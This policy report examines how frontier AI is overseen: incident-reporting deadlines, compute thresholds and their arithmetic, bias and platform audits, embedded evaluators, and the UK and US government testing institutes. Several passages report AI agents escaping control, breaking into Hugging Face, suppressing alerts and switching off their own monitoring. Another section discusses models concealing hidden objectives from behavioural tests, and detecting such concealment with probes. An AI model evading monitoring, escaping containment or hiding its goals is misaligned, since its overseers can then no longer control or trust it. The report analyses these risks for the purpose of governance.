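The report was still useful because it described something that had already gone wrong, whereas a framework describes what a company expects to go wrong. An incident report lets the people who run the affected system search their records, close any security gap they find and decide whether to warn the public. No system card would have enabled Australian officials to do that. But such a warning becomes less useful with each day of delay, and OpenAI decided when to send it.

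American and European deadlines give some idea of how slow this was, though it's doubtful that they applied. OpenAI would have met California's 15-day limit only if it had learned of the incident on or after 26 August. If it learned of the incident at any point in August, it would have missed the 72-hour limit in New York and Illinois, the EU Code's five-day limit and the 48-hour limit that California's panel proposes. Under the state laws, the company might have had no duty to report, because a loss of control counts only if somebody is hurt.

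A shorter deadline helps only to a limited extent, because it is counted from when the company discovers the incident, and SB 53 doesn't define "discover." Mondaq advises companies to write their own definition. The word could mean the moment when monitoring software records something odd, when an engineer reads the record, or when a lawyer decides that the event qualifies.

A company may also fail to notice an incident. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it days later. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. An August letter to OpenAI from several states, which the Iowa Attorney General's Office signed, quotes press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests and that employees struggled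 to keep up with the data. In October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring.

Requiring developers to report what they know gives them no reason to find out more, and may discourage them from doing so. As a partial remedy, OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, The Next Web reports. However, the proposal defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose that organization's confidential information. This definition would probably not cover an agent that switched off its own developer's monitoring.

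The number of known incidents also depends on how hard each company looks for them. OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and found that agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The state is now using the company's admission of at least eighty losses of control against it. A developer that never did such a review would have a cleaner record. OpenAI complains that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. The complaint has some merit, because Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement.

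Regulators could get a second source of information by collecting reports from the organizations whose systems an agent enters. If Hugging Face reports a break-in and the agent's developer doesn't, officials will know to contact the developer. This wouldn't help if the victim didn't notice the break-in either.

### What unverified disclosure is good for

Disclosures have some use even if nobody checks them, mainly because a published framework turns an intention into a commitment that the state can enforce. Since OpenAI had published a framework, the Midas Project only had to argue that the company had promised a loss-of-control assessment and not published it, rather than that releasing Astra without the assessment was dangerous.

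Disclosure also lets outsiders compare companies. Stelling and colleagues could calculate their 54% figure only because twelve companies had put their practices in writing. If one company tells a regulator that a safeguard is impractical, the regulator can point to another that has already committed to it. Comparison works best when every company answers the same questions, but SB 53 specifies the subjects a framework must cover without specifying the measurements.

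The documents also help insiders report problems. An employee who sees the company skip a promised test can cite the promise, which is much easier than making a general complaint about recklessness. California's panel would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, Jefferson Public Radio reports, and contractors do some of the testing. Law enforcers also use public information. The states that wrote to OpenAI in August based their warning of possible violations on "facts already in the public record".

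### Estimating training compute

Compute reporting leaves less room for vague wording, because the company has to supply a number instead of an essay. A standard formula gives a good estimate for most language models:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

*Parameters* are the model's weights, and *tokens* are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

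Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, 10% below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the company then uses another 2 × 10^24 FLOP to make the model better at solving problems and following instructions, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25 and the model is over the threshold.

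The company therefore has a strong interest in what counts as training. The EU AI Act counts compute cumulatively, and a recital (one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act) includes initial training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by an AI model. The National Law Review notes that SB 53 counts integer as well as floating-point operations, so a company can't stay under the threshold by changing the type of arithmetic. The three states also count later fine-tuning, so the further training counts in all of them as well as in the EU. The model in the example would be subject to the EU's strictest rules but would have used only about a ninth of the compute needed to make it a frontier model in California.

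California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data. A company that used 10^25 FLOP to write practice problems for its model would have to count that compute under EU rules, but could argue that it doesn't have to in California.

The formula can also mislead outsiders who try to check a company's figure, because only the company has all the details they need. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token, the correct estimate is still 9 × 10^24. Someone who knew only the larger number would get 9 × 10^25, which is ten times too high. And when a model learns by attempting problems, much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, so an outsider also needs to know how many it made.

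### What the number leaves out

A regulator who receives a compute figure above the threshold learns that a large model exists and which company has it, but very little about what the model can do, how well its safeguards work or how much risk it poses. California's complaint, for example, alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately leaves them out or removes them while experimenting. A model with its safeguards removed may be far more dangerous than the public version, even though the training compute is the same.

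Training compute becomes a worse guide to capability as training methods improve. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving roughly every eight months. At that rate, matching a model trained today with 10^25 FLOP would take 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP after two years, an eighth as much. Epoch's uncertainty range of five to fourteen months would put the requirement between about a thirtieth and a third of the original compute. Even at a third, a company could build an equally capable model well below the threshold that covered the original.

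Companies can also improve a model's results by using more compute when it runs, which doesn't change the reported training figure. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to produce one token, so a thousand-token answer takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP and a long task that produces ten million tokens takes 2 × 10^18. The long task uses ten thousand times as much compute and may produce results that the short answer never could. For example, CAISI observed that GPT-5.3-Codex was still finding new results after tens of hours.

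*Distillation* creates another gap. A developer uses a large model to write training material for a small one, which learns many of the large model's skills with a fraction of the compute. The table shows the model from the example and a smaller one with 10 billion parameters, trained on two trillion tokens of the larger model's output.

| Invented model | How the compute adds up | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
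|---|---|---|---|
| Large model after initial training | 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^24 | No |
| Large model after further training | 9 × 10^24 + 2 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The same model with its safeguards switched off | No extra training | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Small model that learns from the large one | 1.2 × 10^23 for training + 4 × 10^23 for the large model's writing | 5.2 × 10^23 | No |

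The small model comes to about 5% of the threshold, even when the compute used to generate synthetic data is counted, as the EU requires. It will usually be weaker than the large model, but it may come close on the particular tasks it has learned to copy, and regulators couldn't tell this from its compute figure.

These problems are good reasons to use a threshold for deciding whom to question, but not to abandon it. Lawmakers have few other measures that a company can calculate before it finishes a model and that leave thousands of small developers alone. They need to revise the threshold regularly and have some way of covering a dangerous model that falls below it.

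### Models that stay inside the company

Compute figures should be most useful for models that no customer sees, such as the experimental ones behind the Hugging Face attack. Current laws only partly cover these models. A company that judges an internal model harmless can describe it in one sentence of the risk summary it sends to California, without giving its training compute. The EU's two-week notice is better suited to the purpose, although its scope isn't entirely clear. A recital to the AI Act exempts certain models that companies use purely for internal processes, but states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer could dispute how these statements apply to a model it never intends to put on the market.

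California's panel has suggested that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, and that the state could limit the use of AI to design AI, Jefferson Public Radio reports. This disclosure would measure an activity instead of the size of a model. If that activity rose from 5% of a company's computing to 40% in a year, officials would learn of an important change even if the company had released nothing.

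It's difficult to decide what counts as automating AI development. A model that designs and runs experiments on its own clearly counts, but it's less obvious whether to include an engineer's use of a model to write half of a program. Each company would have to choose a definition, and different definitions could produce very different figures. The trend within one company would be more reliable than a comparison between companies, as long as the company kept its definition the same.

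### The 2023 order and a check from the cloud

The US government briefly had a national reporting scheme. In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to make companies report to the Commerce Department. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The lower threshold was meant to cover small models that might pose unusual risks.

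Besides a compute figure, the order required companies to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their adversarial tests. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second had to report those clusters too. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days, so the government would have known where a model using that much compute could be trained before anyone started training it.

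In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finished the rule. The government released little about what companies had told it, so the episode is poor evidence for or against compute reporting.

Under the order, officials would still have depended on the companies' own figures. Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed a way to check such figures in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). Many developers rent their computers from cloud providers, which record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, at least for billing. A government could ask the provider to confirm what the developer reports.

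For the model in the example, such a check might work as follows. Suppose its developer rents chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, and that they average 40% of this during training. To reach 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the developer needs 6.25 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for 26 days. The report is plausible if the provider's records show about that many chip-hours, but if they show 60 million, the developer would need to explain the difference.

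The check is much weaker near a threshold. If the chips had achieved 50% of their top speed instead of 40%, the same 6.25 million chip-hours would have produced 1.125 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer would have had to notify the Commission. The provider can't tell from its bills which figure is right, because the developer knows far more about how efficiently its software ran.

Other weaknesses in reporting by compute providers are harder to fix by calculation. A developer can split its work among several providers, so that each sees only a part. A provider may not know which chip-hours a developer used for training and which for serving users, and it can't inspect the developer's data to find out without breaking promises of confidentiality. Some of the largest developers, such as Google, own their data centres, so regulators have no outside provider to ask. Others rent from investors with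 a stake in their success, as Anthropic does from Amazon and Google.

A cloud provider's records could expose a developer that reports only a tenth of its real training compute, if the provider is independent and its records cover the whole run. The records would be of little use in a dispute over a 20% discrepancy.

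## What audits of AI systems and companies have found

Illinois will not require an audit of a frontier developer until 2028, so what is known about compulsory AI audits comes mainly from two older laws, which cover hiring software in New York City and large online platforms in the European Union. Neither law deals with catastrophic risk, but under both, the audited company hires the auditor, as it will in Illinois.

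### Bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that scores or filters job candidates, if the employer relies on the output heavily enough. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for racial and sex bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates about the tool.

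The audit consists mostly of comparing the rates at which the software selects people from different groups. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's *impact ratio* is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

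For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

The students found no audit for about 95% of employers, but those employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. They may not use such software, may have put the report where the students didn't find it, or may have decided that the law doesn't apply to them. Two employers can use identical software and have different legal duties, because the law's definition of covered software depends on how much weight each employer gives to the score. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers used the term "null compliance" to mean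 that nobody on the outside can tell whether a missing audit is a breach.

Some employers probably had audits and kept them private. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet people who work in the audit industry said in interviews for a companion study that many hiring tools, and possibly most, fall below that level. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This can be sensible, because the city can fine an employer at most $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring a much larger discrimination case. In Grossman's theory, buyers can tell that a silent seller is hiding something bad, but here an employer hiding a bad result looked the same as one with nothing to report.

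The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for employers such as warehouses and supermarkets. The students also didn't apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants.

### What the auditors had measured

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit under the law that they could find up to November 2024. Two of the six authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group. The team found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. An audit contains many ratios and counts toward the 53% if any one of them is below 0.8, so the contrast with the earlier study is smaller than it seems.

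They also found a more worrying problem with the data behind the ratios. The law allows auditors to use invented "test data" if an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports did so. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores at random, which would make almost any tool look fair. Employers may also pool their records with those of others using the same software. A company can therefore post an audit that contains little or no information about its own hiring, and readers usually couldn't tell when this had happened.

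In 83% of the audits, the auditor left out some applicants because their race or sex was unknown. Leaving them out can have a large effect. Suppose the software advances 250 of 500 men and 225 of 500 women, so the women's selection rate is 0.9 times the men's. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women and the software rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 225 ÷ 600, or 0.375, and the ratio would be 0.75. If they were all women and the software advanced them, the ratio would be 1.08. The published ratio of 0.9 is therefore compatible with either discrimination against women or a slight advantage for them.

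Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation wherever an audit gave the number of missing people. In the worst case, which they accept is unlikely, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%, which is still high enough that a tool could quite possibly fail without its audit showing a problem.

One audit firm announced that tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool, but employers might have kept failing audits private.

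Most of these practices were legal. The city's rules specify the statistics, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they let the auditor decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor could therefore choose to do very little. The Illinois standard, whether a developer has "substantially complied", leaves similar discretion.

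### Two reviews of the same companies

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of its first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had examined the published bias audits of 32 companies and identified one breach. The state's auditors went through the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential breaches. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, describe. (They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits.)

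Two public offices rarely check the same set of reports, so this comparison is about as close as the AI record comes to directly measuring evaluator capacity. If all 17 breaches were real and included the one the city found, the city's chance of detecting a breach was 1 in 17, or 6%. If only eight were real, it was still 12.5%. At 6%, a company that broke the law all year and was certain to be reviewed would face an expected fine of about $32,000, even if the city imposed the maximum.

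These percentages shouldn't be taken too literally, for several reasons:

- The 17 were *potential* breaches. No court has ruled on them, and the department says it has seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff were looking for failings in the department's work, which may have made them generous in their counting.
- The state's auditors could have missed breaches as well. In that case the city's true detection probability was even lower.
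- The department took the 32 companies from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had published. All of them had posted an audit, so the comparison says nothing about employers that posted none.
- Both reviews covered what companies had published, so the comparison measures how well officials read audit reports. Finding out whether a model can do something dangerous is much harder.

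The gap also doesn't seem to come mainly from a lack of skill. The department had a formal workbook for assessing violations and could have consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but it used neither for its determinations. It blamed limited resources for its approach. California's attorney general plans to hire an AI expert, which will help only if the lawyers who read the companies' filings consult the expert.

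The department relied mostly on complaints from the public and received very few. The state's auditors tested the system by calling the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring software. DLA Piper reports that three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, and Timko and Schmidt mention one caller who was told to complain to the employer. A low number of complaints is weak evidence that a law is working if most complaints get lost.

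The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations and part of another. It agreed to consult the technology office and to use interviews and software demonstrations in its investigations. But it refused to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about, and it would not commit to a full investigation of the 17. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that the department has this power and rarely uses it.

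### Audits of large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act, a separate law from the AI Act, covers online services such as social networks, shops and search engines. Article 37 requires the largest ones, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to undergo an independent audit every year. Each company hires its own auditor, as the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains.

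Nineteen services published their first audits at the end of 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms, carried out 17 of them, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). Two smaller firms carried out the others. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, which also audits hiring software in New York, audited Wikipedia. Many of the audit firms already had relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act’s first risk assessments*.

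KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that 19 of 23 services received a negative opinion overall in the second round, but only 6% of the opinions on individual obligations were negative, down from 11% a year earlier. The share of fully positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%. The report describes the trend as steady improvement. That may be right, though KPMG is one of the auditors, and more lenient audits could produce the same numbers.

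Auditors were strictest about the law's most concrete requirements. For example, platforms must promptly tell people what they decided about reported content and how to challenge the decision. Anyone with access to the notices can check whether platforms do this, and auditors gave a negative opinion on it in 43% of the second-round reports.

Articles 34 and 35, by contrast, require platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, for example to fundamental rights or public debate, and there are no settled benchmarks for doing so. Albert read all nineteen first-round reports and found that auditors had mostly checked procedures, such as whether a platform had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to some countermeasure. At least three auditors advised their clients to write clearer policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment, but avoided the harder question of whether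 a particular feature should have had one. The safety frameworks that American states require resemble Articles 34 and 35 much more than the rule on notices, so AI auditors will probably tend to check procedures too.

The methods are part of the problem. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), which concentrated on recommendation systems and advertising, found inconsistent methods and little technical depth in first-round audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors followed a general standard with roots in financial auditing, under which they inspect documents, watch staff carry out a procedure, interview managers, and repeat some procedures themselves. This works reasonably well for an accounting system, which behaves the same way until someone changes it, but less well for a recommendation system, which reacts to each user and keeps changing.

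They cite earlier research that shows what such an audit can miss. TikTok tells users why they are seeing a video. Researchers set up accounts that had never commented on anything, yet for 34% of the videos, TikTok's explanation was that the user had commented on similar ones. An auditor who confirmed that the explanations existed, and perhaps read a few, would have had no reason to object. Solarova and colleagues want audits to also include an evaluation in which auditors simulate users, for instance by creating accounts that behave like a child's and recording which advertisements they receive.

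### The auditor that X replaced

FTI Consulting was the only first-round auditor to give negative opinions on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendations, content moderation and advertising contributed to these risks. X claimed to have separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but did not give FTI the assessment.

The European Commission was already investigating X on the same subject. An industry group whose members include EY, Deloitte and KPMG says auditors should often withhold their opinion in such cases, because the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. For this reason, auditors gave no opinion on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round. Albert suspects that the auditors were also worried about liability if the Commission later contradicted them. FTI gave its opinion anyway.

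X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. For the second round it hired BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO issued no conclusion on any obligation over which the Commission was investigating X. Albert asks whether companies have already captured the audit system.

X may have changed auditors for other reasons, and some European audit rules require companies to rotate auditors. Paid auditors also sometimes give their clients negative opinions. Wikipedia had none in the first round and the highest share of any service in the second. Only AliExpress and X had changed auditors, so Wikipedia's auditor had become much harsher. But the case of X shows that a client can respond to negative opinions by hiring a different auditor, and that the law does nothing to prevent this. The Gujarat trial removed this option by assigning auditors at random.

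Withholding an opinion also has a cost for the regulator. The audits are supposed to give the Commission a second view of a company's conduct, and under the industry's guidance that view disappears in just the cases the Commission finds most suspicious. In the end the Commission has had to rely on its own work. KPMG counts 58 formal requests for information, which led to 15 investigations. Three of those had concluded by January 2026, two with binding commitments from the company and one with a fine. (The fine was €120 million, for X, over transparency rather than systemic risk.)

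### Outsiders inside frontier companies

Evaluators of frontier AI have usually worked without a legal mandate. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments use only public information and products that anyone can buy. Developers that offer further access do so under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public seldom sees. The developer can then influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published. Specialist groups such as METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI have tested models before release under these voluntary arrangements.

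After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the incident. Such an investigation needs internal records, because testing the public product wouldn't show what a group of agents did in a company's test environment. With good records, outsiders can reconstruct the sequence of events and compare it with the company's account. They can't recover events that the monitoring software failed to record, which matters here because the press reported that OpenAI had disconnected monitoring in earlier tests. A study of one incident also can't show how serious OpenAI's other losses of control were.

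OpenAI has cited independent reports in its defence against California's lawsuit. A court weighing such a report would want to know who paid for it, who chose the records the investigators saw, and whether the company could change the text.

An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's, much like the examiners bank regulators station inside large banks. The main attraction is that embedded evaluators can notice things they didn't know to ask for, while an auditor who visits once a year mostly sees what the company has prepared. Anthropic has a standing arrangement with three tiers of access for outsiders, and six METR staff are in the top tier.

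METR has the right to publish its findings, subject to permitted redactions. Some information clearly has to be redacted, such as instructions for defeating a safeguard, but readers need to be able to tell what kind of information is missing. An evaluator who can write "we disagree with the company's risk rating, and have left out the technical reason" has told the public most of what it needs to know. If the company could remove the disagreement as well, the right to publish would be worth little. Embedded evaluators also depend on the company's goodwill, since no American law requires a developer to let them in or keep them.

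Anthropic's appointment of the consulting firm Accenture drew the objection that Accenture has a conflict of interest. Large consulting firms are especially prone to such conflicts because they sell other services besides auditing. A firm that also advises a developer, or is paid to install the developer's products for other businesses, could lose far more than the audit contract if it published a damaging report. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose all such financial relationships and to observe a waiting period when staff move between an auditor and a developer.

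### Matching access to the claim

Independent audits can provide very different amounts of assurance, and Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* to distinguish them. At AAL-1, the lowest level, the auditor relies considerably on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word, and examines the company more broadly. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

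In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-1 was the highest level anyone was achieving. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They considered the two highest levels impossible for now, for technical and organizational reasons. If they are right, no audit that a state could order today could rule out serious deception by the company. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that could gain from a larger market for audits, but here they are acknowledging a limitation of audits.

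The levels describe an audit as a whole. For a regulator with one specific claim to check, it's more useful to ask what each kind of access can reveal:

| What the evaluator can use | What it can establish | What the evaluator must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The public product and published documents | Whether the company published what it promised, and how the model treats ordinary users | Unpublished test results, and everything about internal models |
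| A connection for sending the model large numbers of tests | That the model has a certain ability, or that a safeguard fails | That the model lacks an ability it didn't show, and that the company will release the same version |
| Internal records | Which tests the company ran, what they found, and when staff learned of an incident | That the records are complete |
| Staff, training data and the model's inner workings | Whether the records match what employees saw, what the model learned from, and some signs of concealed behaviour | Anything that current methods can't detect or that the company has hidden well |

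More access helps an auditor only if it is the right kind for the claim being checked. In the dispute over the risk tiers that OpenAI didn't publish for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, the main factual question is whether OpenAI ever assigned them. One internal document might settle that, while a week of testing the models wouldn't help. Testing is more useful for checking a claim that a safeguard works. UK AISI found a way past the Codex safeguards in about ten hours, which reading the minutes of OpenAI's safety meetings would not have revealed.

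Checking the autonomy claim about GPT-5.3-Codex would require several kinds of access. An evaluator could show that the claim was false by getting the model to work alone for days. If the model failed, the evaluator would want OpenAI's internal records, to see whether its engineers had got better results with different tools. Talking to those engineers might be even more useful, since people who use a model every day often know things nobody has written down.

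### Claims that behavioural tests can't settle

Claims that something is absent pose a further difficulty. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests, which look only at what a model does, cannot verify some safety claims. Their main example is the claim that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose one model has no such objective, and another has one but conceals it whenever it is being tested. Both produce the same test record, so an evaluator can't use the record to tell them apart. Better behavioural tests don't help as long as the second model keeps recognizing them.

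The argument is sound as far as it goes, but how much it matters depends on how reliably a model can conceal itself. Suppose an evaluator begins with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden objective, and that a model without one always passes the test. The result of a pass is then:

- If a model with a hidden objective always passes too, the suspicion stays at 10% and the test was useless.
- If it passes half the time, the suspicion falls to about 5%.
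- If it passes only one time in five, the suspicion falls to about 2%.

Behavioural tests are therefore still worth running against models that are bad at hiding. But an evaluator doesn't know how well a given model hides, and can't find out from the test itself. More capable models are also more likely to hide well.

Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient for showing that a model has a capability and for measuring properties such as bias or robustness. They define the *audit gap* as the difference between the access that a law's claims would require and the access that outside evaluators normally get. Of the seven laws and guidelines they compared in detail, California's SB 53 had the widest gap. They judged that better access arrangements could close the EU's gap, at least in principle.

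Seth and Sankarapu's reading of SB 53 seems too demanding. The law requires a developer to describe how it handles catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model getting around oversight, but not to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. They acknowledge that a company can satisfy the text of a law without anyone being able to verify the underlying claim, and that judging how much access is necessary involves some interpretation. So there is a gap, but it is mostly between what the law requires and what the public may believe it guarantees.

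Examining a model's internals could help auditors. In one experiment, teams tried to uncover a hidden objective planted in a model, and those with tools for studying its internals did much better than a team that lacked access to the model's data. Researchers have also trained *linear probes*, simple detectors that use a model's internal signals, to detect deception. In realistic scenarios, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

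Those are impressive numbers, but deception may be rare in ordinary use. If one answer in a thousand is deceptive, a probe that reads 100,000 answers will catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of its warnings would be correct. An investigator could still use the warnings to choose which answers to examine more closely, but a regulator couldn't justify fining the company on the basis of a single warning. Seth and Sankarapu themselves say that these methods aren't yet mature enough to close the gap. The methods also require access to the model's weights or internal signals, which evaluators don't normally get under current laws.

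### Whether there are enough evaluators

A common objection to compulsory audits is that too few people could carry them out, and the EU's Code of Practice already makes provision for such a shortage. Brundage and colleagues list expanding the auditing sector quickly without lowering its quality as one of the most urgent challenges.

The older laws suggest that the number of audit firms can grow quickly once companies have to buy audits. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 organizations that had audited hiring software in New York within about sixteen months of the law taking effect. In Europe, the big accounting firms audited almost all the largest platforms in the first year. The supply of competent audits did not grow as quickly, as the random applicants in New York and the shallow technical work in Europe show. Among AI safety specialists, METR, Apollo Research, FAR.AI and UK AISI have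 all expanded their testing of models before release. But Seth and Sankarapu argue that over the same period some of the largest laboratories turned away from ambitious research into how models work internally, which is the expertise needed to verify the hardest claims.

Frontier AI is easier to audit than hiring software in one respect, because there are very few companies to audit. If five developers each took in six embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has done with METR, they would need thirty people. If the five instead released twenty models a year between them, and each model needed a team of six for eight weeks, the work would take 960 person-weeks, or about twenty full-time staff. Both figures are rough and leave out managers, security specialists and time spent learning a company's systems, so the real number might be three or four times as high, which would still be only perhaps a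 hundred people.

Finding those hundred people is still difficult, because AI companies want to hire them too and can pay them more. Funding also matters, because if the sector grows by selling audits to the companies it examines, its largest customers will be a handful of developers, and losing any one of them could ruin a small firm. Brundage and colleagues say that other ways of paying auditors need urgent study. They also want governments to create an "auditor of auditors", which Illinois lacks, with the power to withdraw a firm's accreditation. It would be modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies.

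## Government bodies that test AI models themselves

A government that doesn't want to depend on auditors paid by developers can employ its own testers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has the money and staff to test frontier models but no legal right to demand access to them. CAISI, its American counterpart, also lacks that right and has far less money. The EU AI Office has had the right since August 2026 but is short of staff.

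### The UK institute depends on permission

Britain set up UK AISI in 2023. In its research plans, DSIT (2025), the ministry responsible for the institute, allocated it £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The government added £120 million in its October 2026 budget, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. The same budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

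Despite its funding, the institute relies on developers to give it early access to models under voluntary agreements. In September 2026, that access turned out to depend on the US government as well. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A US official said the aim was to secure American systems first. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request.

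Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only certain US organizations could use it. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. But UK AISI still had some access, as it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. He didn't promise that the testing would last. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him as saying that a country that relies on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

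The government has not proposed to replace these agreements with a legal right. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told IT Pro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that Narayan's plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Parliament has also had some trouble overseeing UK AISI. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that UK AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting.

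### CAISI's budget and the halt on its reports

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It is small, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led OpenAI's work on making models do what people intend. CAISI also draws on specialists from other agencies, including the Defense and Energy departments and the National Security Agency, through a taskforce described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. These specialists give it access to knowledge about weapons that few private testers have.

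Its leadership has been much less stable. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His replacement resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). No statute sets out CAISI's duties, and its agreements with developers are voluntary.

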